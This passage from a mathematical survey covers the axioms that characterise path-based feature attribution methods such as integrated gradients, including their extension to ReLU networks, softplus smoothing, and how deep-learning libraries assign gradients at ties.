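Requiring shares that do not depend on units or zero points doesn't recover the theorem either. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan claimed in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample using a path that goes around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then along the diagonal to (1, 1). They stretch this path to fit other endpoints, which makes the shares invariant. For F = x₁x₂², the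 circuit contributes (−1, 1) and the diagonal (1/3, 2/3), so the shares are (−2/3, 5/3). The share of x₁ is negative even though F never falls when an input rises.

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) still repeats the uncorrected claim that the path method is the only one satisfying completeness, additivity and dummy, and cites Friedman for it.

### Why positivity forces the paths to be monotone

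Non-decreasing positivity, the repair by Lundstrom and colleagues, excludes the detour. The function x₁x₂ is constant on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so it never decreases there and the axiom rules out negative attributions, but the detour gives x₂ an attribution of −1.

The axiom excludes everything except averages of monotone paths, though this is less obvious. The reason is easiest to see when demands come in whole units, the case that Moulin and Vohra (2003) study in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*. The partial demands between 0 and x then form a grid, with an arrow from each point to every point that has one more unit of a single good. Under additivity and dummy, agent i's share is a weighted sum of the cost increases across the arrows that raise good i.

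None of these weights can be negative. For any arrow that raises good i, there is a cost that rises by 1 across that arrow and by 0 across all the other arrows that raise good i. This cost may fall when other goods increase, but we can add a second cost that depends only on the other goods and rises steeply enough to make the total non-decreasing. By dummy, the addition does not change agent i's share, which equals the weight of the chosen arrow. Since the total cost never falls, the weight is at least 0.

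Completeness then makes the weights a flow in which one unit leaves the origin, one unit arrives at x, and inflow equals outflow at every point in between. Moulin and Vohra use this flow representation to show that such a rule is a mixture of routes through the grid. All the arrows point upwards, so every route is monotone. In the x₁x₂ example, the last leg of the detour runs against an arrow, which gives that arrow a weight of −1.

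### The repaired theorem for smooth functions

Friedman's theorem is the continuous counterpart of this result, and Lundstrom and colleagues reduce the attribution problem to it. They prove that, for continuously differentiable models and a fixed baseline, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. One direction is easy. Monotone paths give non-negative shares when F never decreases, because each input's slope and movement then have the same sign.

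The other direction requires turning F into a cost function. The example F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 0), illustrates each step.

The proof first shows that the shares depend only on the function's values inside the box with x′ and x at opposite corners. If G and H agree inside the box, then G − H and H − G are both zero there. Neither decreases between x′ and x, so by positivity both have non-negative shares. By linearity, the shares of H − G are the negatives of those of G − H, so all of them are zero, and G and H have the same shares. The region cannot be made much smaller, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness contradicts a local version of the dummy axiom, which would depend only on a small neighbourhood of the input.

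Next, the proof shifts the box to put the baseline at zero and reflects every input that decreases along the path, so that all inputs increase. In the example the new coordinates are y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 1 − x₂. The path now runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the function becomes y₁(1 − y₂) = y₁ − y₁y₂. Monotone paths stay monotone under this change. In general the proof also subtracts the constant F(x′) from the function.

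The function may still decrease as an input rises. In the example, its slope in y₂ is −y₁, which can be as low as −1. But a continuously differentiable function on a closed box has bounded slopes, so adding a large enough multiple of each coordinate makes it non-decreasing. Here, adding y₂ is enough and gives y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂. This is a cost function because it is zero at the origin and non-decreasing on the box. Positivity ensures that its shares are non-negative, as Friedman's definition of a rule requires. His theorem therefore gives a probability distribution on monotone paths that represents the rule for this function and every other cost function.

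The last step is to remove the added term. Because the term is a multiple of y₂, dummy gives every other input a share of zero, and completeness gives y₂ the term's whole change. Every path method divides the term this way, so subtracting its shares from both sides leaves the original function's shares on one side and the same average over paths on the other. For example, integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each input for the cost y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂. Subtracting the added term's shares, (0, 1), leaves (1/2, −1/2). Calculating directly along the path (t, 1 − t) gives the same shares, ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = 1/2 for x₁ and −∫₀¹ t dt = −1/2 for x₂.

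Positivity restricts only functions that never decrease between the two endpoints, and linearity extends the theorem's conclusion to all other functions. The theorem therefore still allows negative shares when a model's output can decrease.

### Extending the theorem to networks with kinks

Lundstrom and colleagues extended the result to ReLU and max networks in the same 2022 paper, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restated it more precisely in 2025. Let A be a method that satisfies the four axioms and gives shares for all real-analytic functions, and let μ be the distribution on monotone paths from x′ to x that represents it on those functions. Let F be a network with finitely many units, built from real-analytic layers, ReLUs and maxima. Then A divides F(x) − F(x′) by averaging path methods over the same μ, provided that two conditions hold:

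- A is defined for F at this baseline and input.
- For almost every path γ under μ, the times t at which γ(t) lies on the boundary of the region where F is analytic form a set of length zero.

The boundary in the second condition contains all the kinks. The 2022 version requires the path to meet this boundary in "a null set", which is ambiguous because in two or more dimensions the whole path has zero volume. The 2025 version measures the time the path spends on the boundary, which is the quantity the proof requires.

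The proof bounds an input's share in a network with kinks above and below by its shares in smooth functions. As before, we may assume that the baseline is zero and that every input rises. We fix an input i.

Every layer is Lipschitz on a bounded box, so the network F is too. Some constant L therefore bounds the absolute value of every partial derivative of F wherever that derivative exists.

If a Lipschitz function never falls as xᵢ rises, input i's share is non-negative, even if the function falls as other inputs rise. To see this, add large enough multiples of the other inputs to make the function non-decreasing in every input. Input i's share of the new function is non-negative by non-decreasing positivity, and the added terms contribute nothing to that share by dummy. The argument above for a single arrow of the grid uses the same trick.

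**Smooth functions with smaller slopes.** Let f equal ∂F/∂xᵢ where F is analytic and −L on the boundary. Because f takes its lowest possible value on the boundary, it is lower semicontinuous, meaning that it can jump down at a point but not up. By a theorem of Baire, some increasing sequence of continuous functions therefore converges to f at every point. Polynomials can approximate these continuous functions as closely as one likes, and lowering each polynomial slightly keeps it below f. This gives polynomials fₘ that lie below f, stay within fixed bounds and converge to f at every point. Integrating fₘ with respect to xᵢ gives a polynomial Fₘ with ∂Fₘ/∂xᵢ = fₘ.

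Along any line on which only xᵢ varies, the slope of F is at least that of Fₘ wherever both slopes exist. A Lipschitz function of one variable is the integral of its slope, so F − Fₘ never decreases as xᵢ increases. One-input positivity then implies that input i's share of F − Fₘ is non-negative, and linearity gives Aᵢ(F) ≥ Aᵢ(Fₘ).

Fₘ is smooth, so by the smooth theorem, Aᵢ(Fₘ) is the average over μ of the path integrals of fₘ. As m grows, fₘ converges to ∂F/∂xᵢ at almost every moment on almost every path, because the paths spend no time on the boundary. The dominated convergence theorem, which lets us exchange a limit and an integral when the functions share a bound, then gives Aᵢ(F) ≥ the average over μ of the path integrals of ∂F/∂xᵢ.

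Repeating the argument with smooth functions whose slopes lie above those of F, and with +L on the boundary, gives the opposite inequality. The two bounds are equal, which proves the theorem.

For example, integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 2/3 for F = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope of the ReLU is a step from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Replacing the step with a ramp that rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1/m gives a smoothed function whose slope is continuous and never exceeds the step. Its share for x₁ is 2/3 − 1/(6m). A ramp that rises from 0 at z = −1/m to 1 at z = 0 never lies below the step, and gives x₁ a share of 2/3 + 1/(6m). Any rule that satisfies the axioms and equals integrated gradients on smooth functions must therefore give x₁ a share between these two values, which for m = 10 are 0.65 and about 0.683. Both values approach 2/3 as m grows, so the rule must give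 x₁ exactly 2/3.

| Hypothesis | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| A is linear and defined for F | Writing the share for F − Fₘ as Aᵢ(F) − Aᵢ(Fₘ) |
| F is Lipschitz | Making a function non-decreasing with a linear term, and recovering F from its slopes |
| Dummy | Discarding the linear term |
| Non-decreasing positivity | Turning an inequality between slopes into one between shares |
| A is an ensemble of monotone path methods on smooth functions | Computing the shares for Fₘ |
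| Almost every path spends no time in kinks | Passing to the limit |

The argument uses completeness only when it applies the smooth theorem. The inequalities do not depend on the lemma that kinks have zero volume, although the lemma makes the condition on paths plausible. The argument fails at the first step for functions with jumps, because they are not Lipschitz.

The theorem needs the condition that A is defined for F because it doesn't show that a rule for smooth functions extends to every network. It determines the shares only if A already assigns shares for F and the paths avoid ties.

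### Several rules satisfy the axioms at a tie

For max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the ReLU's input z = x₁ − x₂ is zero along the whole diagonal path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For every m, the lower ramp has slope 0 at z = 0 and the upper ramp has slope 1, so the inequalities only show that x₁'s share is between 0 and 1. By completeness, x₂ gets the rest.

No argument can close the gap, because different rules satisfy all four axioms and match integrated gradients on every smooth function, yet divide this maximum differently.

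To construct them, consider functions that are the sum of a continuously differentiable function and a continuous piecewise-linear function with finitely many pieces. This class contains all pure ReLU networks. Give a share of zero to any input that does not change between baseline and input, and hold it fixed, so that all the remaining n inputs change. Choose n directions v₁, …, vₙ, none of which is a combination of the others. At each point y of the straight path, use the gradient at a point slightly to one side:

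gradient used at y = limit of ∇F(y + εv₁ + ε²v₂ + … + εⁿvₙ) as ε falls to 0.

For small ε, the first direction matters most. Each later direction matters only where moving in the earlier ones leaves the point on a kink. One direction may not be enough. For example, if the function is the maximum of three inputs and all three are equal, lowering x₃ leaves x₁ and x₂ tied, so a second direction is needed to separate them.

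The limit always exists. The kinks of the piecewise-linear part lie in finitely many hyperplanes a · z = b. At the displaced point, a · z − b is a polynomial in ε, and it is not identically zero because a non-zero vector a cannot be perpendicular to all n directions. For small positive ε the polynomial therefore keeps one sign, so the displaced point stays inside one linear piece, where the gradient is constant. The smooth part's gradient converges to its value at y.

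Input i's share is (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the average of the i-th component of this gradient along the path. This rule satisfies the four axioms for the following reasons.

- **Linearity** holds because the rule evaluates every function at the same displaced points, and the limit of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the limits.
- **Dummy** holds because a slope that is zero everywhere has the limit zero.
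- **Completeness** holds because the gradient used for the piecewise-linear part always lies in its Clarke subdifferential, and every such choice gives the correct total.
- **Non-decreasing positivity** holds because the path lies inside the box between its endpoints, and so do the displaced points for small ε. If F never falls between x′ and x, no input's slope there has the wrong sign, and neither does its limit.

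On a smooth function, the limit is the ordinary gradient, so the rule is integrated gradients. The rule is also integrated gradients for any other function in the class, provided the path crosses the function's kinks without running along them.

For the maximum, let v₁ point along x₁ and v₂ along x₂. The displaced point is (t + ε, t + ε²). Its first coordinate is larger, so the gradient is (1, 0) and x₁ gets the whole share. Swapping the directions makes the gradient (0, 1), and x₂ gets the whole share. Mixing the two rules with weights λ and 1 − λ also preserves the axioms and gives the division (λ, 1 − λ). Every division that the inequalities allow therefore comes from a rule that satisfies all four axioms.

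These rules never violate dummy, because each gradient they use is a limit of true gradients of the whole network. Choosing slopes separately for each unit can violate it. The rules disagree because no axiom favours one side of a tie over the other. Stronger axioms can settle the disagreement. Haimanko proves that, for piecewise-linear costs, only one rule satisfies the five axioms of the Aumann-Shapley theorem, which include consistency and rescaling invariance.

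### The conjecture about paths that turn back

One could respond to the x₁x₂ example by allowing the detour. Non-monotone paths, which turn back, occur in practice. For example, conductance, which measures how much of a change in output passes through a hidden unit, is a path method in the space of hidden values. A hidden unit's value can rise and then fall as the input moves steadily from baseline to final value. Lundstrom and colleagues therefore regard non-monotone paths as potentially useful.

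They conjecture that completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, without positivity, characterise ensembles of arbitrary paths whose lengths have a common upper bound. The bound is necessary because the average over paths may otherwise fail to converge. For F = x₁x₂ on the unit square, each clockwise circuit of the boundary adds (1, −1) to the shares. If a path makes (−2)ᵏ circuits with probability 1/2ᵏ, where negative numbers mean anticlockwise circuits, the k-th term contributes (−1)ᵏ to the first share, and the sum does not converge.

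Later work on the axioms has not pursued the conjecture. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do not return to it in their 2025 work. Zhang and colleagues fix the path before stating their axioms, and Sarpong and Commey observe that each characterisation of integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

For demands in whole units, the corresponding statement is true. Without positivity, the weights on the arrows can be negative, but completeness still makes them a flow of one unit from 0 to x. Such a flow is an ordinary path plus a combination of closed loops. A path can go out to a loop, circle it several times and return the same way, so that the trips out and back cancel. Choosing how many times the path circles the loop, and with what probability, produces any required weight.

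In the continuous problem, loops can be arbitrarily small, and the conjecture fails even for smooth networks. For two inputs, a baseline of (0, 0), an input of (1, 1) and the midpoint p = (1/2, 1/2), define

A₁(F) = IG₁(F) + (∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂)(p) and A₂(F) = IG₂(F) − (∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂)(p).

The added terms cancel, so completeness holds. Differentiation is linear, and the mixed derivative is zero if F ignores either input, so linearity and dummy hold as well. The rule also depends only on the function and not on its implementation. Now let

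F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + (1/k) sin(k(x₁ − 1/2)) sin(k(x₂ − 1/2)).

Both partial derivatives lie between 0 and 2 for every k, so an ensemble of paths of length at most ℓ gives each input a share of at most 2ℓ in absolute value. But the mixed derivative at p equals k, so A₂(F) is at most 2 − k, which is below −2ℓ for large enough k. Therefore no ensemble of paths of bounded length gives these shares. The same function shows that A violates non-decreasing positivity, since F never decreases but x₂ gets a negative share.

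The mixed derivative also explains the original counterexample. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) shows that when one deforms a path between fixed endpoints, the change in shares depends on the mixed partial derivatives of F in the region the path sweeps across. In two dimensions, the total shift from one input to the other is the integral of the mixed derivative over that region. For x₁x₂, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and the detour sweeps across a unit square, so exactly 1 moves from x₂ to x₁. To add the mixed derivative at the single point p, a path would have to circle a square of side h around p about 1/h² times, in the limit as h shrinks to zero. The total length of these circuits, about 4/h, grows without limit.

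The conjecture holds for smooth functions if we add a continuity axiom: for some constant K, the share of input i is at most K times the maximum of |∂F/∂xᵢ|. By the Riesz representation theorem, the share of input i is then the integral of ∂F/∂xᵢ against a signed measure for that input. Completeness implies that these measures form a flow from x′ to x, as on the grid. Subtracting the flow along the straight line leaves a flow with no source or sink. Smirnov showed that such a flow can be split into curves of a fixed length, and *Smirnov-decompositions of vector fields* (Rodríguez-Arenas and Wengenroth, 2024) gives detailed proofs.

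These curves need not be closed, but their starting points have the same distribution as their end points. Connecting both ends of every curve to x′ by straight segments therefore adds contributions that cancel overall, and it turns the curves into loops of bounded length. The rule is reproduced by paths that first go around a loop, enough times to keep the total probability at or below 1, and then follow the straight line to x. Non-decreasing positivity implies the continuity condition with K = |xᵢ − xᵢ′| and also allows the paths to be chosen monotone.

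## Which axioms single out integrated gradients when derivatives may be missing?

The axioms of the path-method theorem allow every average of monotone paths, including the Shapley-Shubik rule, so they do not single out the straight-line path that integrated gradients uses. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give stronger sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Three of their results cover networks with ReLU units and max pooling, if the path avoids ties.

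### Symmetry and proportionality

One result starts from monotone path methods and adds two axioms, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Symmetry requires inputs i and j to get equal shares if swapping them never changes F and they have the same baseline and the same final value. Affine scale invariance extends rescaling invariance to changes of zero point, so switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius does not change the shares.

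Symmetry alone does not single out integrated gradients. Lerma and Lucas construct a monotone path that is straight when the two inputs start equal and end equal, and curved otherwise. This path satisfies symmetry because the axiom only constrains the straight case. Adding affine scale invariance lets us rescale every input that changes so that it runs from 0 to 1. Symmetry then forces these inputs to stay equal along the path, which makes the path a diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from x′ to x.

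To prove that symmetric inputs must move together, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a test function that itself has kinks. Suppose that xᵢ runs ahead of xⱼ between a moment when both equal a and a later moment when both equal b. The test function is the product xᵢxⱼ, held at a² below that value and at b² above it:

F(x) = a² + ReLU(xᵢxⱼ − a²) − ReLU(xᵢxⱼ − b²)

F changes only while xᵢ is larger than xⱼ. During that time the slope in xᵢ is xⱼ, the smaller of the two, so xᵢ gets the smaller share even though F is symmetric. On the path (t, t²), for example, a = 0 and b = 1, and the shares are ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 for xᵢ and ∫₀¹ t · 2t dt = 2/3 for xⱼ.

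This theorem holds for functions with kinks because it assumes a path method, and the path formula still works when the path only crosses the kinks.

Another result does not assume a path. Its axioms are completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Proportionality requires that if the baseline is zero and F depends only on the sum of the inputs, the shares are proportional to the inputs' final values. This requirement is average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods. On smooth functions, the result follows from Friedman and Moulin's theorem.

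For networks with kinks, the proof uses the same squeeze between smooth functions that Lundstrom and colleagues used to extend the path-method theorem. Their argument uses the dummy axiom to discard a linear term in the inputs other than i. Dummy is not assumed here, but the linear term is smooth, so the method already agrees with integrated gradients on it and assigns zero to input i.

### Symmetric monotonicity

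Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, started from the incentives of managers inside a firm. Young required that if a product's marginal cost falls at every level of output, its unit cost in the accounts should fall too, and proved without assuming additivity that the Aumann-Shapley rule is the only symmetric method with this property. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices*, the theorem concerns differentiable cost functions.

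Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's version for attribution compares per-unit attributions, meaning an input's share divided by its change, Aᵢ(x, x′, F)/(xᵢ − xᵢ′). In cost sharing this is the price. Let F and G be real-analytic functions, and let inputs i and j both change. Symmetric monotonicity requires the following:

if ∂F/∂xᵢ ≤ ∂G/∂xⱼ at every point of the box between x′ and x, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F)/(xᵢ − xᵢ′) ≤ Aⱼ(x, x′, G)/(xⱼ − xⱼ′).

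An input that does not change must get a share of zero. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this axiom leaves only integrated gradients.

When two slopes are equal, the axiom's inequality holds in both directions, so the per-unit attributions must also be equal. Take F = x₁x₂² with baseline (0, 0). Its slope in x₁ is x₂², which is also the slope in x₂ of G = x₂³/3. G depends only on x₂, so dummy and completeness give x₂ the whole of G's change, which is 1/3 at the input (1, 1). The per-unit attribution of x₁ for F must therefore also be 1/3, and completeness leaves 2/3 for x₂. Integrated gradients gives the same shares, but this derivation does not assume a path.

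The same argument extends to products of more inputs, one input at a time. For x₁x₂x₃, the slope in x₁ is x₂x₃, which is also the slope in x₃ of x₂x₃²/2. That function has only two inputs, so the previous step has already determined its shares. Linearity then extends the result to all polynomials. For any other analytic function, there are polynomials whose slopes in xᵢ lie just below and just above the function's own slope, and monotonicity puts the function's share between the polynomials' shares.

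### Comparing secant slopes

The axiom compares partial derivatives at every point of the box, so a single kink prevents the comparison. For example, if F = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) on the box between (0, 0) and (1, 1), neither partial derivative exists on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. The axiom's condition therefore has no meaning on that line, although integrated gradients is still well defined.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer two remedies. One keeps symmetric monotonicity for smooth functions and adds non-decreasing positivity, which lets the squeeze carry the result over to networks with kinks. The other changes the axiom itself by replacing the derivative with a secant slope, the change in output over a small step z divided by z. This is available at every point, whether or not F has a kink there. Write eᵢ for a unit step in input i. The new condition is that for every point y in the box there is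 some ε > 0 such that, whenever 0 < |z| < ε and both steps stay in the domain,

[F(y + zeᵢ) − F(y)]/z ≤ [G(y + zeⱼ) − G(y)]/z.

The conclusion about per-unit attributions stays the same.

In the ReLU example, this version fixes the shares completely. Let s = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, and compare the secant slope of F in x₂ with that of 2F in x₁:

| Point | Small step z | Slope of F in x₂ | Slope of 2F in x₁ |
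|---|---|---|---|
| s > 0 | either sign | 2 | 2 |
| s < 0 | either sign | 0 | 0 |
| s = 0 (the kink) | z > 0 | 2 | 2 |
| s = 0 (the kink) | z < 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slopes are equal everywhere, so the per-unit attribution of x₂ for F equals that of x₁ for 2F. By linearity, this is twice the per-unit attribution of x₁ for F. Both inputs rise by 1, so x₂'s share is twice x₁'s. The shares add up to 2, so x₁ gets 2/3 and x₂ gets 4/3, which match the integrated gradients values.

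The bound ε must be allowed to shrink near a kink. At s = 0.1, a step of z = −0.1 takes x₂ past the kink but x₁ only up to it, so the two secant slopes are 1 and 2. For steps smaller than 0.05, both slopes are 2.

The secant version also implies non-decreasing positivity, so that axiom need not be assumed separately. If F never falls as the inputs move from baseline to final value, comparing it with the zero function shows that no share is negative. Integrated gradients satisfies the secant axiom because the partial derivatives of both functions exist at almost every point on the path. The secant slopes tend to these derivatives as z shrinks, so the derivatives satisfy the same inequality, and integrating preserves it.

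### The restriction to paths without ties

All three theorems concern methods that give shares only where integrated gradients is defined. The theorems therefore don't cover max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the two inputs are tied.

Suppose we dropped the restriction and applied the secant axiom to this case. The secant slope of the maximum in x₁ is always between 0 and 1, so comparing the maximum with the functions 0 and x₁, whose slopes are 0 and 1, shows that x₁'s share is also between 0 and 1. No smooth function gives a tighter bound. If a smooth function G has slopes in x₁ at least as large as the maximum's, they are at least 1 wherever x₁ > x₂ and, by continuity, on the diagonal, so G's per-unit attribution is at least 1. Similarly, a smooth function with slopes no larger than the maximum's has a per-unit attribution of at most 0.

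Comparing this maximum with other functions that have kinks does not determine its shares either. The rules that evaluate the gradient slightly to one side of the path can divide the maximum in any proportion from (0, 1) to (1, 0), yet they all satisfy the secant axiom on sums of smooth and piecewise-linear functions. F and G both have gradients at the points these rules use, so an inequality between secant slopes becomes an inequality between the derivatives that the rules average. The symmetry axiom would give each input 1/2, but the theorem that uses it covers only path methods, which assign no shares here.

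Lundstrom and Razaviyayn word the restriction slightly too loosely. They count a path method as defined when the partial derivatives exist at almost every point on the path, which still allows some cases where inputs are tied. Let F be the median of three inputs, which a ReLU network can compute as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ minus the largest and the smallest. On the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), all three inputs equal t. Moving any one of them leaves the median at t, because the other two still equal t. All three partial derivatives therefore exist and are zero, and integrated gradients gives shares of (0, 0, 0). But the median rises from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients violates completeness, contrary to the claim that it satisfies the axioms on this domain. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, has the same problem wherever an image is uniformly bright and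 the baseline is black.

Lerma and Lucas's theorem on completeness avoids the problem by requiring F to be differentiable at almost every moment along the path. Differentiability is stronger than having partial derivatives, because it requires a single linear function to approximate F in all directions. Sarpong and Commey also assume differentiability along the path for the uniqueness of integrated gradients. The three theorems hold if we limit them to paths that spend no time on the boundary of the region where F is analytic, as the path-method theorem does.

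### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterise integrated gradients by how it divides products of powers. Each input's share is proportional to its exponent, so for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, x₁ gets 100/101 of the change. A continuity axiom extends this to other analytic functions by requiring the shares for a function's Taylor polynomials around the baseline to converge to the shares for the function.

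Taylor polynomials cannot reach past a kink. Near the baseline (0, 0), ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) is flat, so all of its Taylor polynomials are zero, although the output rises by 2 on the way to (1, 1). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore approximate the network by an analytic one, replacing each ReLU with the softplus function

s_α(z) = ln(1 + exp(αz))/α.

Softplus is a ReLU with a rounded corner, and a larger α makes the corner sharper. The two differ most at z = 0, by ln(2)/α, so the output of the softplus network F_α converges to that of F as α grows.

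Even when the outputs converge, the shares may not converge to those of the limit. The function sin(k(x₁ − x₂))/k stays within 1/k of zero, yet along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) its gradient is (1, −1), so its shares are 1 and −1 for every k. The gradients have to converge as well. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that there is an open set U, covering all of the input box except a set of zero volume, on which F has a gradient and the gradient of F_α converges to it. If almost all of the straight path lies in U, the integrated gradients of F_α converge to those of F.

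The proof goes through the network layer by layer. The slope of softplus is 1/(1 + exp(−αz)), which tends to 1 for positive z and to 0 for negative z, but equals 1/2 at z = 0 for every α. At a given input, each ReLU is in one of three situations:

- It receives a non-zero value. For large α the corresponding softplus unit receives a value of the same sign, and its slope tends to the slope of the ReLU.
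- It receives zero throughout a small ball around the input, for instance because the units feeding it are all off. The softplus slope may not settle on 0 or 1, but it multiplies a gradient that tends to zero, so the product vanishes.
- It receives zero at this input but not throughout any ball around it. The gradients may then fail to converge. Such inputs have no volume, for the same reason that kinks have none, and U leaves them out.

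Softplus slopes never exceed 1, and the other layers have bounded slopes on a bounded box. A single bound therefore holds for all the gradients when α is large, so the shares converge by dominated convergence. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* extends its attribution result from smooth models to ReLU networks using a different smoothing, a local weighted average of the network's output.

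For the unit ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), z = 3t − 1 along the path, and the integral has a closed form. The share of x₁ in the softplus version is

∫₀¹ 1/(1 + exp(−α(3t − 1))) dt = [s_α(2) − s_α(−1)]/3.

The share of x₁ is about 0.605 for α = 1, 0.649 for α = 2 and 0.6662 for α = 5, approaching 2/3. The share of x₂ is always twice as large. The shares converge quickly because the softplus slope is higher than the ReLU slope just before the kink and lower by the same amount just after it, so most of the error cancels.

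The condition on the path applies to the kinks of the hidden units as well as those of F. Let z = x₁ − x₂ and F = ReLU(z) − ReLU(ReLU(z)), which is zero everywhere and gives both inputs a share of zero. In the softplus version, the first term has slope 1/2 at z = 0. The second has slope 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, because the inner unit outputs ln(2)/α, where the outer unit's slope is 2/3. Since z = 0 along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the shares on that path are 1/6 and −1/6 for every α. F has no kinks, but its units are at their kinks along the whole path, and the path lies outside U.

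Replacing ReLU with softplus does not repair the characterisation by Taylor polynomials, because a function can be analytic everywhere on the box while its Taylor series converges only near the baseline. For the softplus version of ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), the series around (0, 0) diverges at (1, 1) once α exceeds π/√8, or about 1.11. Integrated gradients' shares for the Taylor polynomials sum to the change in those polynomials, so the shares cannot converge either, and integrated gradients violates the continuity axiom. The characterisation needs a narrower class of functions, such as those whose Taylor series and its first derivatives converge uniformly on the box. This problem does not affect the softplus theorem, which does not use Taylor series.

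## What do software and smoothed networks return at a tie?

Integrated gradients is undefined at many ties, but programs that compute it return numbers anyway. They get their gradients from automatic differentiation, which uses the chain rule to multiply the slopes of individual operations. A software library must therefore assign every operation a slope at every point, including its kinks. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) reports that the widely used deep-learning libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. With this convention, the shares at a tie depend on how the programmer wrote the function.

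### One function, several programs

Consider max(x₁, x₂) between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), where the inputs are tied along the whole path.

- In the form ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the ReLU receives zero throughout, so its slope counts as 0 and only the added x₂ contributes. The gradient is (0, 1) and the shares are (0, 1).
- In the form ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, the same reasoning gives (1, 0).

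Both answers satisfy completeness, as does every choice of ReLU slope at a tie. Each breaks symmetry, because the shares are unequal even though swapping the inputs leaves the maximum unchanged. Together they break implementation invariance, because the two programs compute the same function but return different shares. A more balanced way to write the maximum, which Boustany uses in test code, is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/2) + ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/2). Both ReLUs have slope 0 at the tie, so the shares are (1/2, 1/2).

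Choosing a different slope for ReLU at zero would not solve the problem. Suppose the library sets this slope to s. Then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives x₁ a share of s, and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives it 1 − s, so they agree only if s = 1/2. Applying ReLU twice leaves the function unchanged, but ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂ gives x₁ a share of s². This equals s only if s is 0 or 1, so no value of s makes all three programs agree.

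The function need not even have a kink. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, discuss the program ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes x. Its derivative is 1, but automatic differentiation returns 0 at x = 0. With two inputs, this error can last for the whole path, as it did for |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|. The program

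ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₂

computes x₁ and ignores x₂. On the diagonal both ReLUs have slope 0, so the software returns the gradient (0, 1) and gives x₂ all of the credit. The correct shares are (1, 0), so the program's answer violates dummy.

### What libraries do with tied maxima

Libraries also provide built-in maximum operations, which have their own conventions. At a kink of a convex function, PyTorch's general rule is to use the candidate gradient with the smallest norm. This gives 0 for ReLU at zero and (1/2, 1/2) for max(x₁, x₂) where x₁ = x₂.

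Not every function in the library follows this rule. According to PyTorch's *torch.amax* documentation, `amax` divides the gradient evenly among tied entries, and so does `max` when it runs over a whole array. But `max` along a single axis sends the entire gradient to one entry. A reply in the forum thread *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim* explains that along an axis the function also returns the position of the extreme value, so the gradient goes to that position. In another thread, *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1*, a user computes gradients at the array (1, 1) and gets (0.5, 0.5) with `torch.max` and (1, 0) with Python's built-in `max`.

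Even if each maximum splits credit equally between its tied inputs, the final shares depend on how the code is written. If three tied inputs go through max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃), the inner maximum gets half of the credit and splits it between x₁ and x₂, so the shares are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). A single `amax` over the three inputs gives each 1/3.

In Baidu's PaddlePaddle library, `max` breaks completeness at ties. According to PaddlePaddle's *amax* documentation, `max` passes the full gradient to every tied maximum, while `amax` splits it evenly among them. In the documentation's example with five tied entries, each gets 1 from `max` and 0.2 from `amax`. For max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal, `max` therefore gives the gradient (1, 1), and the shares add up to 2 although the output rises by 1. The chain rule that guarantees the correct total at a tie does not apply here because (1, 1) is not in the Clarke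 subdifferential.

For max pooling, Boustany reports that the libraries' standard implementation gives the whole gradient to the first tied entry in the pooling window. In the earlier image with two identical patches, the output is the larger of two equal filter responses, r₁ from the left patch and r₂ from the right, and it rises by 1. The credit for each patch is then:

| How the code computes the larger response | Left patch | Right patch |
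|---|---|---|
| Standard max pooling, left patch first in the array | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(r₁ − r₂) + r₂ | 0 | 1 |
| `amax` in PyTorch or PaddlePaddle | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| `max` in PaddlePaddle | 1 | 1 |

If the patches are two panes of a window, standard max pooling produces a heat map with the left pane bright and the right pane blank. The network treats the panes identically, and the difference comes from the order in which the array stores the pixels. Someone reading the map could easily conclude that the network relies on the left pane.

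### Softplus at a tie

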